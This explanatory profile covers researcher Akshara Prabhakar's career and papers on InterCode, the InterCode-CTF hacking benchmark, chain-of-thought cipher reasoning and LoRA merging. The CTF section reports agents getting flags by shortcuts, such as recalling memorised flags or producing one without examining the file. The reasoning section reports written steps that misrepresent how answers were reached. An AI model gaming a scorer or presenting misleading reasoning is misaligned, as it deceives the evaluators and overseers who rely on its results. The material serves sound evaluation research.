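# Akshara Prabhakar: career and research on language agents and reasoning

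## Who is Akshara Prabhakar, and how did she get from Princeton to Salesforce?

Akshara Prabhakar is an applied scientist at Salesforce AI Research, the business-software company's research arm. She studies how to test and train programs that use language to carry out tasks, and how much of their apparent reasoning is real. Her Salesforce staff profile highlights two projects: CRMArena, a set of test tasks modelled on customer-service work, and xLAM, a family of models that operate other software. As a master's student at Princeton University, she worked on InterCode, a framework for testing models that write and run code, and on a study of how models reason when they write out their steps. Nearly all of this is joint work. She was second author of InterCode and first author of the reasoning study, and on some of the larger papers she is listed in the middle of twenty or more authors.

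### The terms her work uses

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. If a customer asks where a parcel is, a language model can produce a fluent reply, but without access to the order, the details would be guesses. A language agent is a language model that acts in several steps, by running code or calling tools, and reads the results. It might look up the customer's account, find the order number, query the courier's system, get an error because the number has an extra digit, correct it, and then answer. An early mistake can spoil every later step, so a model that chats well may still make a poor agent.

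A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, it could be a hundred parcel queries, each with a recorded correct outcome. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. If it checks only the final reply, it will pass an agent that guessed right and fail to catch one that wrote a polite answer but refunded the wrong order.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are two ways of changing a model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on data for a narrower purpose. For instance, the model might learn to imitate a few thousand transcripts of parcel queries that staff handled well. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions instead of copying transcripts, a program or a second model scores the outcomes, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. Someone has to write the scoring, and the model may learn to score well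 in ways nobody wanted. A benchmark with automatic scoring already supplies much of what reinforcement learning needs, so it is a short step from testing agents to training them, and Prabhakar has taken that step in her career.

### The dates

Most of the dates below come from Prabhakar's website. It is the only source for the years of her first degree, the timing of the Microsoft internship, the month she joined Salesforce, her teaching, her master's thesis, a student scholarship from an AI conference and her first paper, on malware. Her universities, Salesforce, a scholarship foundation and a public bibliography confirm the rest of the outline.

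| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | B.Tech in information technology, National Institute of Technology Karnataka (NITK), Surathkal |
| 2022–2024 | Master's in computer science, Princeton University |
| Summer 2023 | Internship as an applied scientist, Microsoft |
| September 2023 | Siebel Scholars award, class of 2024 |
| June 2024 | Joins Salesforce AI Research as an applied scientist |
| October 2026 | Co-first author of a paper on Koa, a Salesforce language model |

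### Surathkal and the internships

NITK is a public engineering institute on the coast of Karnataka, in south-west India. Prabhakar graduated with its Institute Gold Medal, which she says was for the highest grade average in her batch. NITK's *UG GOLD MEDAL LIST* shows an Institute Medal for each branch of engineering, with "P Akshara" as the medallist in information technology. This is very probably Prabhakar, though the entry has only an initial for the surname. If so, "batch" means the information technology students in her year, not the whole institute.

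Her undergraduate papers vary in topic. The first, which she wrote with Bhawana Rudra for a 2020 security conference, was about detecting malware in executable files, which a computer runs directly as programs. She then wrote two papers on hospital data with Sowmya Kamath, her research mentor at NITK. The 2021 paper combined the structured part of a patient's record (values in fixed fields) with the free text of clinical notes to predict which group of diagnostic codes applied. The 2022 paper used only the notes for patient phenotyping, which means identifying patients who share a condition or a set of traits. Prabhakar was first author of both, sharing first authorship of the 2021 paper with a fellow student, Shidharth S.

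Two more of her papers were on subjects other than medicine. One, CL-NERIL, written with Gouri Sankar Majumder and Ashish Anand, dealt with named-entity recognition in Indian languages, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Many of these languages have little hand-labelled text, and a cross-lingual model is meant to apply what it has learned from a language with more. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the paper as a two-page student abstract at the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. She received a student scholarship from the conference for it.

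The last of the group, by Deeksha Varshney, Prabhakar and Asif Ekbal, appeared in 2022 at NAACL, the main North American conference on language processing. It described a dialogue model that draws on a store of commonsense facts and on background text about the topic. The model also tracks who or what a conversation is about by working out which earlier name a later "she" or "it" refers to. It beat earlier systems on two benchmark datasets, in both automatic and human evaluations. Of the early papers, this one is closest to her later work, but its model only generates replies and cannot look anything up during a conversation or change anything.

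She also did four internships. The Siebel Scholars Foundation's profile lists her as an applied scientist at Microsoft and Amazon and a software engineer at Goldman Sachs and Samsung Research. She interned with Microsoft's advertising team between her two years at Princeton. The foundation does not date the other three internships, but it wrote the profile during her second year at Princeton, so they came before the Salesforce job.

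### Narasimhan's group in 2022

Prabhakar's adviser at Princeton was Karthik Narasimhan, who had been building language agents for some years before they became popular. He finished his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017, spent a year at OpenAI, where he contributed to the first GPT language model, and came to Princeton in 2018. Princeton now lists him as an associate professor. He is also head of research at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, so he and Prabhakar now work in similar businesses.

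Narasimhan's research programme had two halves, which Waters (2023), in *Danqi Chen and Karthik Narasimhan, experts in natural language processing, receive NSF*, described as learning by doing and learning by reading. An agent should improve through its own experience and also use what people have already written. The early test beds were text games, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Narasimhan traces this work from Text-DQN in 2015, which learned such games by reinforcement learning, to CALM in 2020, which used a language model to propose sensible commands.

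Two projects from 2022, the year Prabhakar arrived, applied the approach outside games. WebShop was a simulated online shop in which an agent had to find and buy a product that matched a written request. ReAct was a prompting method that combined reasoning and action, which researchers had mostly used language models for separately. The model writes a line of reasoning, takes an action, reads the result, and uses it to write the next line. In the parcel example, the agent would read the error from the courier's system before writing its next line of reasoning, and could notice the extra digit. According to Innovators Under 35, a list of young researchers, the method made agents easier to control, since a person can read the reasoning that precedes each action. CRMArena, which Prabhakar helped build at Salesforce two years later, still included ReAct prompting among its set-ups for testing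 models.

By 2023 the group had turned to code, which suits this kind of research because a computer returns a definite result or error message, and nobody has to simulate a shop. The group's work on code that year included InterCode and SWE-bench. Prabhakar was second author of InterCode and of a companion paper on hacking contests, which won the best paper award at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Narasimhan and two of his other students were co-authors of both papers.

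John Yang, the first author of both, was also a master's student under Narasimhan. He went on to co-create SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real problems that users have reported in open-source software, and SWE-agent, a system for doing so. The *SWE-agent* paper argues that language agents are a new kind of computer user and would work better with interfaces designed for them. Yang is now a doctoral student at Stanford University.

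Shunyu Yao is the best known of the three students. He introduced ReAct, then Tree of Thoughts, a method that lets a model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack from the bad ones. He came to Princeton in 2019 intending to work on computer vision but switched to language and reinforcement learning under Narasimhan, according to 零态LT (2026) in *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边*. He moved to OpenAI in 2024, according to Yu (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*. He has since become chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent, and in November 2026 he answered users' questions about its new Hy4 model, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks*.

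### The master's degree

Outside her own research group at Princeton, Prabhakar worked closely with Princeton Language and Intelligence, an initiative devoted to large language models, and with psychologist Thomas Griffiths's Computational Cognitive Science Lab. Her work with the lab led to the reasoning study, which she wrote with Griffiths and R. Thomas McCoy. They tested a language model somewhat as a psychologist might test a person, varying one feature of a simple puzzle at a time and observing where the model made errors. She also co-wrote *Language Models as Science Tutors*, a 2024 paper with 22 authors. Its senior authors, Sanjeev Arora and Danqi Chen, directed Princeton's language-processing group with Narasimhan.

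In September 2023 she became a Siebel Scholar. The award goes to graduate students in business, computer science and bioengineering. Deans choose the recipients for academic achievement and leadership. The Siebel Scholars Foundation (2023) named 83 students that year, five of them at Princeton. Each received $35,000 towards the final year of study (Princeton University, *Five Princeton students named 2024 Siebel Scholars*, 2023).

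Prabhakar lists herself as co-head teaching assistant for COS 324, Princeton's introductory machine learning course, in all four of her semesters there, from autumn 2022 to spring 2024. That was a fairly heavy commitment alongside her research, especially since InterCode came out in June 2023, at the end of her first year.

The title of her 2024 thesis, *Exploring Reasoning and Interactive Benchmarking of Language Models*, combines the two subjects of her Princeton papers. Her study with Griffiths and McCoy is about reasoning, while InterCode is about interactive benchmarking, in which a model tries something, sees what happens and tries again. The thesis is the only work on her publication list without a co-author.

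### Salesforce

She joined Salesforce AI Research in June 2024. Some of her Princeton work came out after that: the reasoning study in July, and *LoRA Soups*, a paper on merging skills that a model has learned separately, in October.

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which holds a company's records of customers, sales and support cases. It also sells agents that work on those records, under the name Agentforce. The technical problem was familiar to someone trained in Narasimhan's group, since these agents also have to choose an action, read the result and choose the next. But a mistake can do more harm in a CRM system, where a bad command can alter a real customer's record, than in a coding benchmark, where it wrecks a disposable test environment.

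Her interests seem to have changed little with the move to Salesforce. The company lists her areas of expertise as agents, benchmarking and reasoning, which nearly describes her thesis. She was still presenting the reasoning work in February 2025, when she gave an invited talk on whether a model's written-out steps are a sign of true reasoning. In 2024 she also mentored newcomers to Ceph, an open-source data-storage project.

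Prabhakar's newer work includes training models. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) presents a language model for business tasks, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing open model. Prabhakar is one of six joint first authors on the paper, which is dated 9 October 2026, and all 26 authors are listed with a Salesforce affiliation. This doesn't quite prove that she still worked there, since people sometimes leave before their work is published, but it is good evidence that she was at the company in autumn 2026, more than two years after she joined.

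## What did her Princeton team find about agents that write code and attempt hacking tasks?

In 2023, most tests of code-writing models graded a model's program without letting the model run it first, so a single typo could fail an otherwise good answer. Programmers run their code, read the errors and fix them. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that lets models work the same way. Other researchers had already let models run their code, but each group used its own set-up, which made the results hard to compare.

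### How InterCode works

A task starts with an instruction in plain English, such as a question about a database. The model responds with code, and InterCode runs it and returns execution feedback, which is the output or the error message. The model then keeps writing code until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. A scoring program compares the result with a reference solution and gives a reward from 0 to 1. Only a reward of 1 counts as a solved task, and the success rate is the share of tasks solved.

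The paper describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual reinforcement learning term for a problem in which an agent cannot see all of its surroundings. The agent cannot see the state of the file system or database directly and learns about it only from the output of its commands. Researchers could train agents in the same loop, although the 2023 paper only tests existing models.

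The code runs in a Docker container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. If an agent deletes every file, it harms nothing outside the container, and the researcher can restore the original state before the next task.

Bash, the first of the three languages covered, is a command language for Linux computers. The team adapted 200 Bash tasks from an older collection. They ask for things like the number of files in a folder or a change to a file's permissions. The reward is:

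reward = 0.34 × s + 0.33 × (1 − erf(n)) + 0.33 × c

Here s is the similarity between the agent's last output and the reference output, and n is the number of file changes that the agent missed or made needlessly. The last term, c, is the share of files that the agent changed correctly, out of those that both it and the reference solution changed. The function erf rises quickly from 0 towards 1, so a single missed or needless change removes about 0.28 of the 0.33 available. The team chose the weights arbitrarily.

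SQL is a language for querying databases. The 1,034 SQL tasks are questions about 20 databases, and the reward measures how much the agent's list of records overlaps with the correct list. The scorer multiplies this overlap by a factor for order, which falls from 1 for the correct order to 0 for the reverse. Suppose the correct answer has three records, and the agent returns those three in the right order plus a wrong one. The overlap is three out of four, so the reward is 0.75, which still counts as a failure in the success rate.

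In each of the 117 Python tasks, the agent writes a short function, and the reward is the share of prepared tests that the function passes. The paper compares models only on Bash and SQL.

### The 2023 results and the catch in them

The team tested seven models with one turn per task, and then with up to ten turns in a set-up called Try Again. They also ran GPT-3.5 with ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and action, and with Plan & Solve, in which the model writes a plan before carrying it out.

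| Model and set-up | SQL tasks solved | Bash tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one turn | 9.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4, Try Again | 73.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5, one turn | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3.5, Try Again | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-3.5, Plan & Solve | 49.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5, ReAct | 58.7% | 20.5% |

All seven models did better with more turns, though one of Google's gained only 1.4 points on SQL. Much of GPT-4's jump on SQL can be explained by its being able to look up the names of the database tables, rather than by skill at fixing its mistakes. In the one-turn test, it had to guess those names. With more turns it could look them up, and about 60% of GPT-3.5's second commands were such lookups.

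The team checked this by putting a full description of the tables into the instructions. GPT-3.5 then solved 67.9% of the SQL tasks in one turn and 72.8% with up to ten, so the advantage of extra turns shrank from about 37 points to 5. Finding out what a database contains is a useful skill, but it differs from debugging. The team did not repeat this check with GPT-4, so it is unknown how much of its 73.7% came from each skill.

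Try Again also gives the model help that it would not have in real use. The model sees its reward after every command, and the task ends as soon as the reward reaches 1, so the model never has to judge whether its answer is right. With ReAct and Plan & Solve, the model decides when to stop.

On SQL, GPT-3.5 did better with ReAct than with Try Again, even though the model had to make that decision itself. The worked examples in the ReAct prompt probably helped, because they show a model looking up the tables before writing its query. With ReAct, only 7% of GPT-3.5's commands failed to run, compared with 46% with Try Again.

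The Bash results were the opposite. ReAct solved less than half as many tasks as Try Again, and both guided methods did worse than a single attempt with no feedback. Part of the reason may be that the Bash scorer looks at the last output and every file change, so an agent that keeps working after getting the right answer can spoil it. Try Again stops once it succeeds. The paper states that explicit reasoning methods generally achieve higher success rates, but its own Bash figures contradict this. Someone who asks an agent for last month's sales has no scorer to confirm the figure, so the ReAct results are closer to ordinary use than the more impressive Try Again ones.

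Each additional turn also tended to help less. In later turns the models often repeated earlier commands or made small changes to a query that was wrong from the start. The team tried 15 of the SQL tasks and solved 13. They tended to split a question into several small queries, while the models usually tried to answer it with one long query. Because the sample was tiny and the team had built the benchmark, the result gives only a rough idea of human performance.

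### Capture the flag

A capture the flag (CTF) contest suits the same loop. The player must find a hidden text string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or file. Scoring is simple because the flag is either right or wrong. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues built InterCode-CTF from 100 problems in picoCTF, a contest for high-school students.

Two of the authors prepared the problems by hand in six hours. They solved each one on the picoCTF website, rebuilt it in a Docker container and solved it again there to make sure an agent could do it. The agent had no web browser, so only two of the 100 problems involve attacking websites.

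GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 problems, with ten turns for each. It solved 20 of the 33 general-skills problems but only 20 of the other 67, which cover more specialised work such as cryptography. GPT-3.5 and two open models received no score because they could not reliably write commands in a form the software could read.

The team concluded that language agents had rudimentary security knowledge but could not carry out multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box". When GPT-4 succeeded, it took 3.9 turns on average, and it solved nothing after the fourth turn. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes. That December, Google similarly reported in *Gemini* (2023) that its models could solve entry-level CTF challenges but struggled with longer exploration and planning.

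### Later results on the same problems

Within about a year, other set-ups had doubled the score. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind had solved 24 of 81 problems with Gemini 1.0, and that EnIGMA, an agent whose developers included Yang and Narasimhan, had solved 72 of 100 using interactive tools, which stay open between commands. Turtayev and colleagues solved 81 of 85 without such tools.

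| Type of problem | GPT-4, 2023 | Turtayev and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 | 29 of 29 |
| Reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) | 7 of 27 | 25 of 26 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 | 14 of 15 |
| Forensics (recovering hidden or deleted data) | 7 of 15 | 10 of 12 |
| Attacks on compiled programs | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Attacks on websites | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
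| Total | 40 of 100 | 81 of 85 |

The totals are not directly comparable. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 problems, mostly because they depended on websites that were no longer available. Their agent had 30 turns instead of ten and up to five attempts at each problem, and solving it once counted as a success. It also used newer models, with GPT-4o for reasoning and commands and o1-preview for planning.

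Their experiments with a single model are better evidence about the 2023 conclusion. With a basic set-up much like the original, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 problems in one attempt. With ReAct, more security tools and a more reliable format for commands, it solved 71 in one attempt, still with ten turns. So the basic set-up had kept GPT-4o from showing most of its ability. GPT-4 may also have had more ability than the 2023 test showed, since its total rose from 40 to 53 when it had ten attempts at each problem.

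The 2023 paper was right about GPT-4 with a plain prompt and ten turns, and it limited its claim to roughly that setup with the words "out-of-the-box". Its results were weaker evidence that the model could not do multi-step work. The problems may not have tested this well, since Turtayev and colleagues' agent often needed only one or two turns.

Some of the improvement might also come from memory, since the picoCTF problems are public and models may have seen solutions during training. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent stuck on one problem submitted the flag from another. They then told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it still got nine right. Seven of these took only a turn or two, though they thought those problems might just be easy. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that most of the improvement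 was real.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined this problem more closely in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*. They ran six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on four CTF benchmarks. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 again and GPT-5.6 Sol, then used the logs to determine how each flag was obtained. Security researchers checked a sample and mostly agreed with the judges. On InterCode-CTF, the typical model recovered 79% of the flags, but judging by the logs, only 64% of those came from a genuine attack.

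The other 36% were not all cheating, since the model had sometimes worked out the flag in its reasoning without running anything. Across the four benchmarks, the most common shortcut was using a flag left in plain view. Getting the flag from memory or an outside source was far less common. But in at least one very suspicious case on InterCode-CTF, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway.

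The 79% does not mean that models had got worse since 2024. Milner and colleagues gave each model one attempt with a $3 spending limit, and at least one of their problems relied on a file the agent could not reach.

### Whether it still separates models

By 2025, InterCode-CTF scores were no longer informative for the strongest models. Google had used the set as the easy level of its hacking tests, followed by its own challenges and then a harder collection from the training site Hack The Box. These tests help Google decide whether a model could automate cyberattacks. A model that failed the easy problems would be very unlikely to manage a real attack, but passing them is little evidence that it could. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company called InterCode-CTF "too easy" and "largely saturated", with little change between the 2.0 and 2.5 models. Google counted a challenge as solved if any of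 several attempts succeeded, which raises scores, but Turtayev and colleagues' agent had already solved 76 of 85 challenges with one attempt at each.

Small models still have trouble with these problems. In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, Nordio and Lotto (2026) tested two versions of Google's Gemma 4 that need less than 6 GB of memory on a modified version of the problems. The smaller one solved 14% in one attempt, and the larger one solved 41% in five. The benchmark is therefore still useful for testing whether a model that runs on an ordinary laptop has basic hacking skills. This matters because the developer of such a model cannot monitor or block what people do with it.

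Problems that every strong model solves may also still help researchers compare models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, used 78 problems from InterCode-CTF and 39 from Cybench, a harder set. The researchers showed a judge model two successful attempts at the same problem and asked which came from the more capable model. They used many such comparisons to estimate how well each model would do on harder problems. In cybersecurity, the average squared error was 0.26, against 1.39 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the previous ones. The method is not yet dependable, since in mathematics it badly underestimated the first models trained to reason at length.

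Researchers who want a plain score now need harder problems. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) describes a model that solved ten challenges across three top-tier competitions, including two that fewer than one in ten human teams solved. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gave partial credit for reaching checkpoints on another set of ten challenges, and the best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35%. Milner and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.5, so that figure is probably out of date.

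### What the team said about misuse

Of the two papers, only the hacking paper focuses on misuse. It warns that language agents might become very good at finding vulnerabilities, manipulating people and breaking into real systems, because they work so much faster and more cheaply than humans. It argues that developers need evidence about what agents can do before they can guide the technology sensibly. On their workshop poster, Yang and colleagues ask whether agents can "perform malicious actions on the digital world with code".

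The 40% score is less reassuring than it sounds because an attacker can tolerate many failures when each takes only half a minute. In the paper, GPT-4 got through its ten turns in under 30 seconds, while the authors needed three and a half minutes for an average problem and up to 15 for a difficult one.

The team released the problems, software and results publicly, which let Google and others reuse the benchmark but also made it easier for the answers to end up in training data. The paper proposes future work on a larger set of problems, more tools, and teams of agents, but its discussion proposes no safeguards against misuse. The preprint of the InterCode paper lacks the section on impacts and risks promised in its appendix.

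The paper appeared at the NeurIPS workshop Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety. Prabhakar reports on her own website that it won a best paper award. The workshop's schedule on the NeurIPS site lists the paper, and the workshop ended with an award ceremony, but the conference's pages do not name the winners.

Prabhakar's website lists no talk on AI risk, and the only invited talk there is the 2025 one on reasoning. She made the hacking paper's warning about misuse jointly with four co-authors, so it is unclear how far it reflects her own emphasis. Her earlier security work included a 2020 malware paper, but that was about protecting computers, not what AI systems might do.

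## What did her studies of reasoning and skill merging show?

InterCode measured how many tasks a model solved, but a right answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed well. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tried to separate these possibilities for chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Real reasoning and shortcuts look much the same from outside on most tasks, so the team chose decoding shift ciphers, a task where they could distinguish the two.

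### Why ciphers suit the question

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. To decode "grj" with a shift of three, count back three places from each letter:

- g → f → e → **d**
- r → q → p → **o**
- j → i → h → **g**

The answer is "dog". The same rule works for any word and any shift, so a model that followed it exactly would always get the right answer.

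Ciphers also let researchers separate difficulty from familiarity. A shift of 13 takes a lot of counting, but it is the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Researchers can choose how probable the answer is, too, because it can be any string of letters.

The team built seven-letter test words and sorted them into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned to them. The most probable group had words like "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable had nonsense like "xcbrouw". The team then tested GPT-4 on decoding 100 words from each group at all 25 shifts, with four kinds of prompt.

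| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give the answer directly | Zero at most shifts |
| Text | Write out one decoded letter at a time | 32% on average |
| Maths | Turn each letter into a number, subtract, and turn it back | Better than text |
| Numbers only | Do the same subtraction on a list of numbers, with no letters | Nearly perfect |

The last result shows that GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, so it would have done as well with letters if writing out steps had made it apply the rule mechanically. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar patterns, although Llama often wrote out steps without being asked.

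### Noise, memory and probability

The team found three influences on accuracy, each with its own predicted pattern. If every step of counting has a small chance of error, accuracy should fall as the shift grows. But a model can also decode a large shift by counting forward instead of back, so that a shift of 25 takes only one step. Accuracy should then fall towards the middle of the range and rise again. GPT-4's accuracy followed this second pattern, apart from a spike at 13. At shifts of 20 to 23, the model sometimes confused the two methods, for instance by moving a letter 20 places forward instead of six.

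Small errors compound because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If a model gets each letter right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a seven-letter word right about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). At 85% per letter, that drops to 32%.

If GPT-4 relies on memorization, its accuracy should be high at common shifts, however difficult they are, and the spike at 13 fits this. The evidence comes mainly from that one shift, because the other common ones, 1 and 3, are also easy. At a shift of 13, moving forward or back leads to the same letter, so confusing the two directions does no harm. This could explain part of the spike, but not why GPT-4 often wrote the wrong letters at 13 and then gave the right word. That pattern suggests that it had another way to reach the answer.

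*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct way to measure a model's preferences among shifts. The method uses random strings, for which no shift is more plausible than another, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

If probability matters, common words should be easier than nonsense at the same shift. They were much easier. The table gives GPT-4's results with the text prompt, out of 100 words in each row.

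| Shift and type of word | All written letters right | Final word right | Wrong letters but right final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13, common | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4 often "corrected" its own work. In the team's example, a model writes the letters S, T, A and Z and then answers "STAY". This fixes an error in the written steps when the right answer is a common word, but introduces one when the right answer is "STAZ". In both cases, the written steps don't fully explain how the model reached its answer. The team reported that final answers were generally less accurate than the written letters, but they were more accurate in three of these four rows.

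The team tested all three influences together with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of counting steps each had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵).

The team also tested whether GPT-4 needed to write the letters down. They told it to work through the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each letter. Accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt, and GPT-4 tended to offer probable words such as "encryption" or "Instagram". GPT-4 therefore needed to write the letters down to benefit from the steps. The quality of the worked example in the prompt hardly mattered, since accuracy stayed about the same when the team filled it with random letters.

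Google Research's *Thinking to recall* reports a contrasting result for simple factual questions. Writing out reasoning helped partly because it let the model do "latent computation", meaning work that does not appear in the words. Both findings could be right, since the tasks differ.

### Whether one puzzle is enough

Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought performance reflects both memorization and "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning". On their conference poster, they call this a "reasonable middle ground" in the debate about whether models reason. In February 2025 Prabhakar gave an invited talk, "Is Chain-of-Thought a Sign of True Reasoning in ...", which her website says was on YouTube. No written account of the talk is readily available, so it is unclear whether she went beyond the paper.

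Decoding ciphers is an odd task, and the team lists relying on a single task as a limitation. Language models read text in chunks that usually contain several letters, which makes work on single letters awkward. The nearly perfect score with numbers suggests that much of the noise came from handling letters. The noise might be smaller in a task such as answering a question about a customer's order.

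The effect of probability has better support from other tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, also found it in decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, and swapping articles with the words before them. Something similar may happen in mathematics. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models did worse on counterintuitive probability problems than on standard exercises, even though many of the counterintuitive ones needed only elementary methods. The wording seemed to trigger a familiar but wrong approach. That study did not isolate the probability of the answer, so its support is only indirect. The general conclusion about memory and probability is therefore fairly convincing, but the exact rise and fall of accuracy with the shift applies only to ciphers.

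### Models trained to reason

In the cipher study, GPT-4 wrote out its steps because the prompt asked for them. OpenAI's o1, released a few months later, was trained with reinforcement learning to produce a chain of thought before answering. McCoy and colleagues, again including Griffiths, tested an early version of o1. It did much better than older models, but its cipher accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more before giving an improbable answer.

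Familiarity seemed to affect o1 less. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% at the much rarer task of using the second letter. The team suspected that these tests were too easy to show a difference. When they had it sort words that all began with "i", it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, it did better at a shift of 13 than at 12, but only when the answers were less probable words.

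In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found that a model's bias toward plausible text can interfere with its reasoning. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, kept treating its decoded text as a possible mistake because the text was nonsense, and often ran out of space before answering. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with the one string they tried, but decoded it correctly. When they asked GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to write a program for the cipher, the program always worked, so someone who just wants a message decoded would do better to let the model run code.

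Models trained to reason did not always score higher. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) encoded passages averaging 134 characters and gave models three examples from which to infer the rule. With a shift of 13, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they did not class as a reasoning model, decoded 83% of the passages exactly, compared with 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and 60% for o1. If errors are independent, a score of 83% on passages of that length requires about 99.9% accuracy per character.

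More recent results suggest that the basic difficulty with letters has largely gone. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) reused Prabhakar's cipher words with a plain step-by-step prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on how much reasoning it did, while GPT-4o solved 79.5%. The experiment used only the most probable words, so it could not show whether nonsense was still harder. In a letter-counting test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models together were correct 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

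Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model's written steps are a trustworthy explanation of its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that these steps can mislead people about how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its internal activity. On one general-knowledge benchmark, they could do this much better than chance before the model began its reasoning. On harder science questions, the answer emerged more gradually, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed more there. GPT-4's self-corrections were an early, simple example of the same problem, because a reader who trusted the letters would have misunderstood where the answer came from.

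### LoRA Soups

Prabhakar's other first-author paper from her Princeton research, *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024), is about training models. Suppose an oven manufacturer wants a chatbot that can answer questions about its products. It has manuals, but no large set of questions and answers to train on. Prabhakar and her colleagues asked whether the manufacturer could train one add-on for the manuals and another for answering questions, then merge them.

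The add-ons are low-rank adapters. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a table unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

ΔW = BAᵀ

For a table with d rows and d columns, B and A each have d rows but only r columns, where r, the rank, is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 32, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full table. Training it takes little compute, and developers can add or remove it without changing the original model.

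The team's merging method, CAT, adds the two finished corrections:

ΔW = α₁B₁A₁ᵀ + α₂B₂A₂ᵀ

The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much each skill contributes, and each layer of the model has its own pair. After training the adapters separately, the team froze them and trained only these weights on a small sample of both training sets.

Several rival methods combine the factors first and then multiply:

ΔW = (α₁B₁ + α₂B₂)(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂)ᵀ

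Multiplying this out produces extra terms, B₁A₂ᵀ and B₂A₁ᵀ, that pair one adapter's B with the other's A. These pairs were never trained together, so there is little reason to expect the extra terms to help. For example, using single numbers instead of matrices, suppose one adapter has B = 2 and A = 3, and the other has B = −2 and A = −3. Both make the same correction, 6. Averaging the corrections gives 6, but averaging the factors first gives 0 × 0 = 0, which removes the skill.

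The main test was GSM-Hard, a set of maths word problems with awkwardly large numbers, which the model solves by writing a short program. The base model was Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 5.9% |
| Code adapter | 8.0% |
| Maths adapter | 14.2% |
| One adapter trained on mixed maths and code data | 18.8% |
| Maths and code adapters merged with CAT | 21.1% |

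The paper's main reported gain, 12% over training on mixed data, is relative and equals 2.3 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from output format, because the model trained on mixed data sometimes failed to write a program, while the merged models almost always wrote one. CAT beat other merging methods by an average of 43%, also a relative figure.

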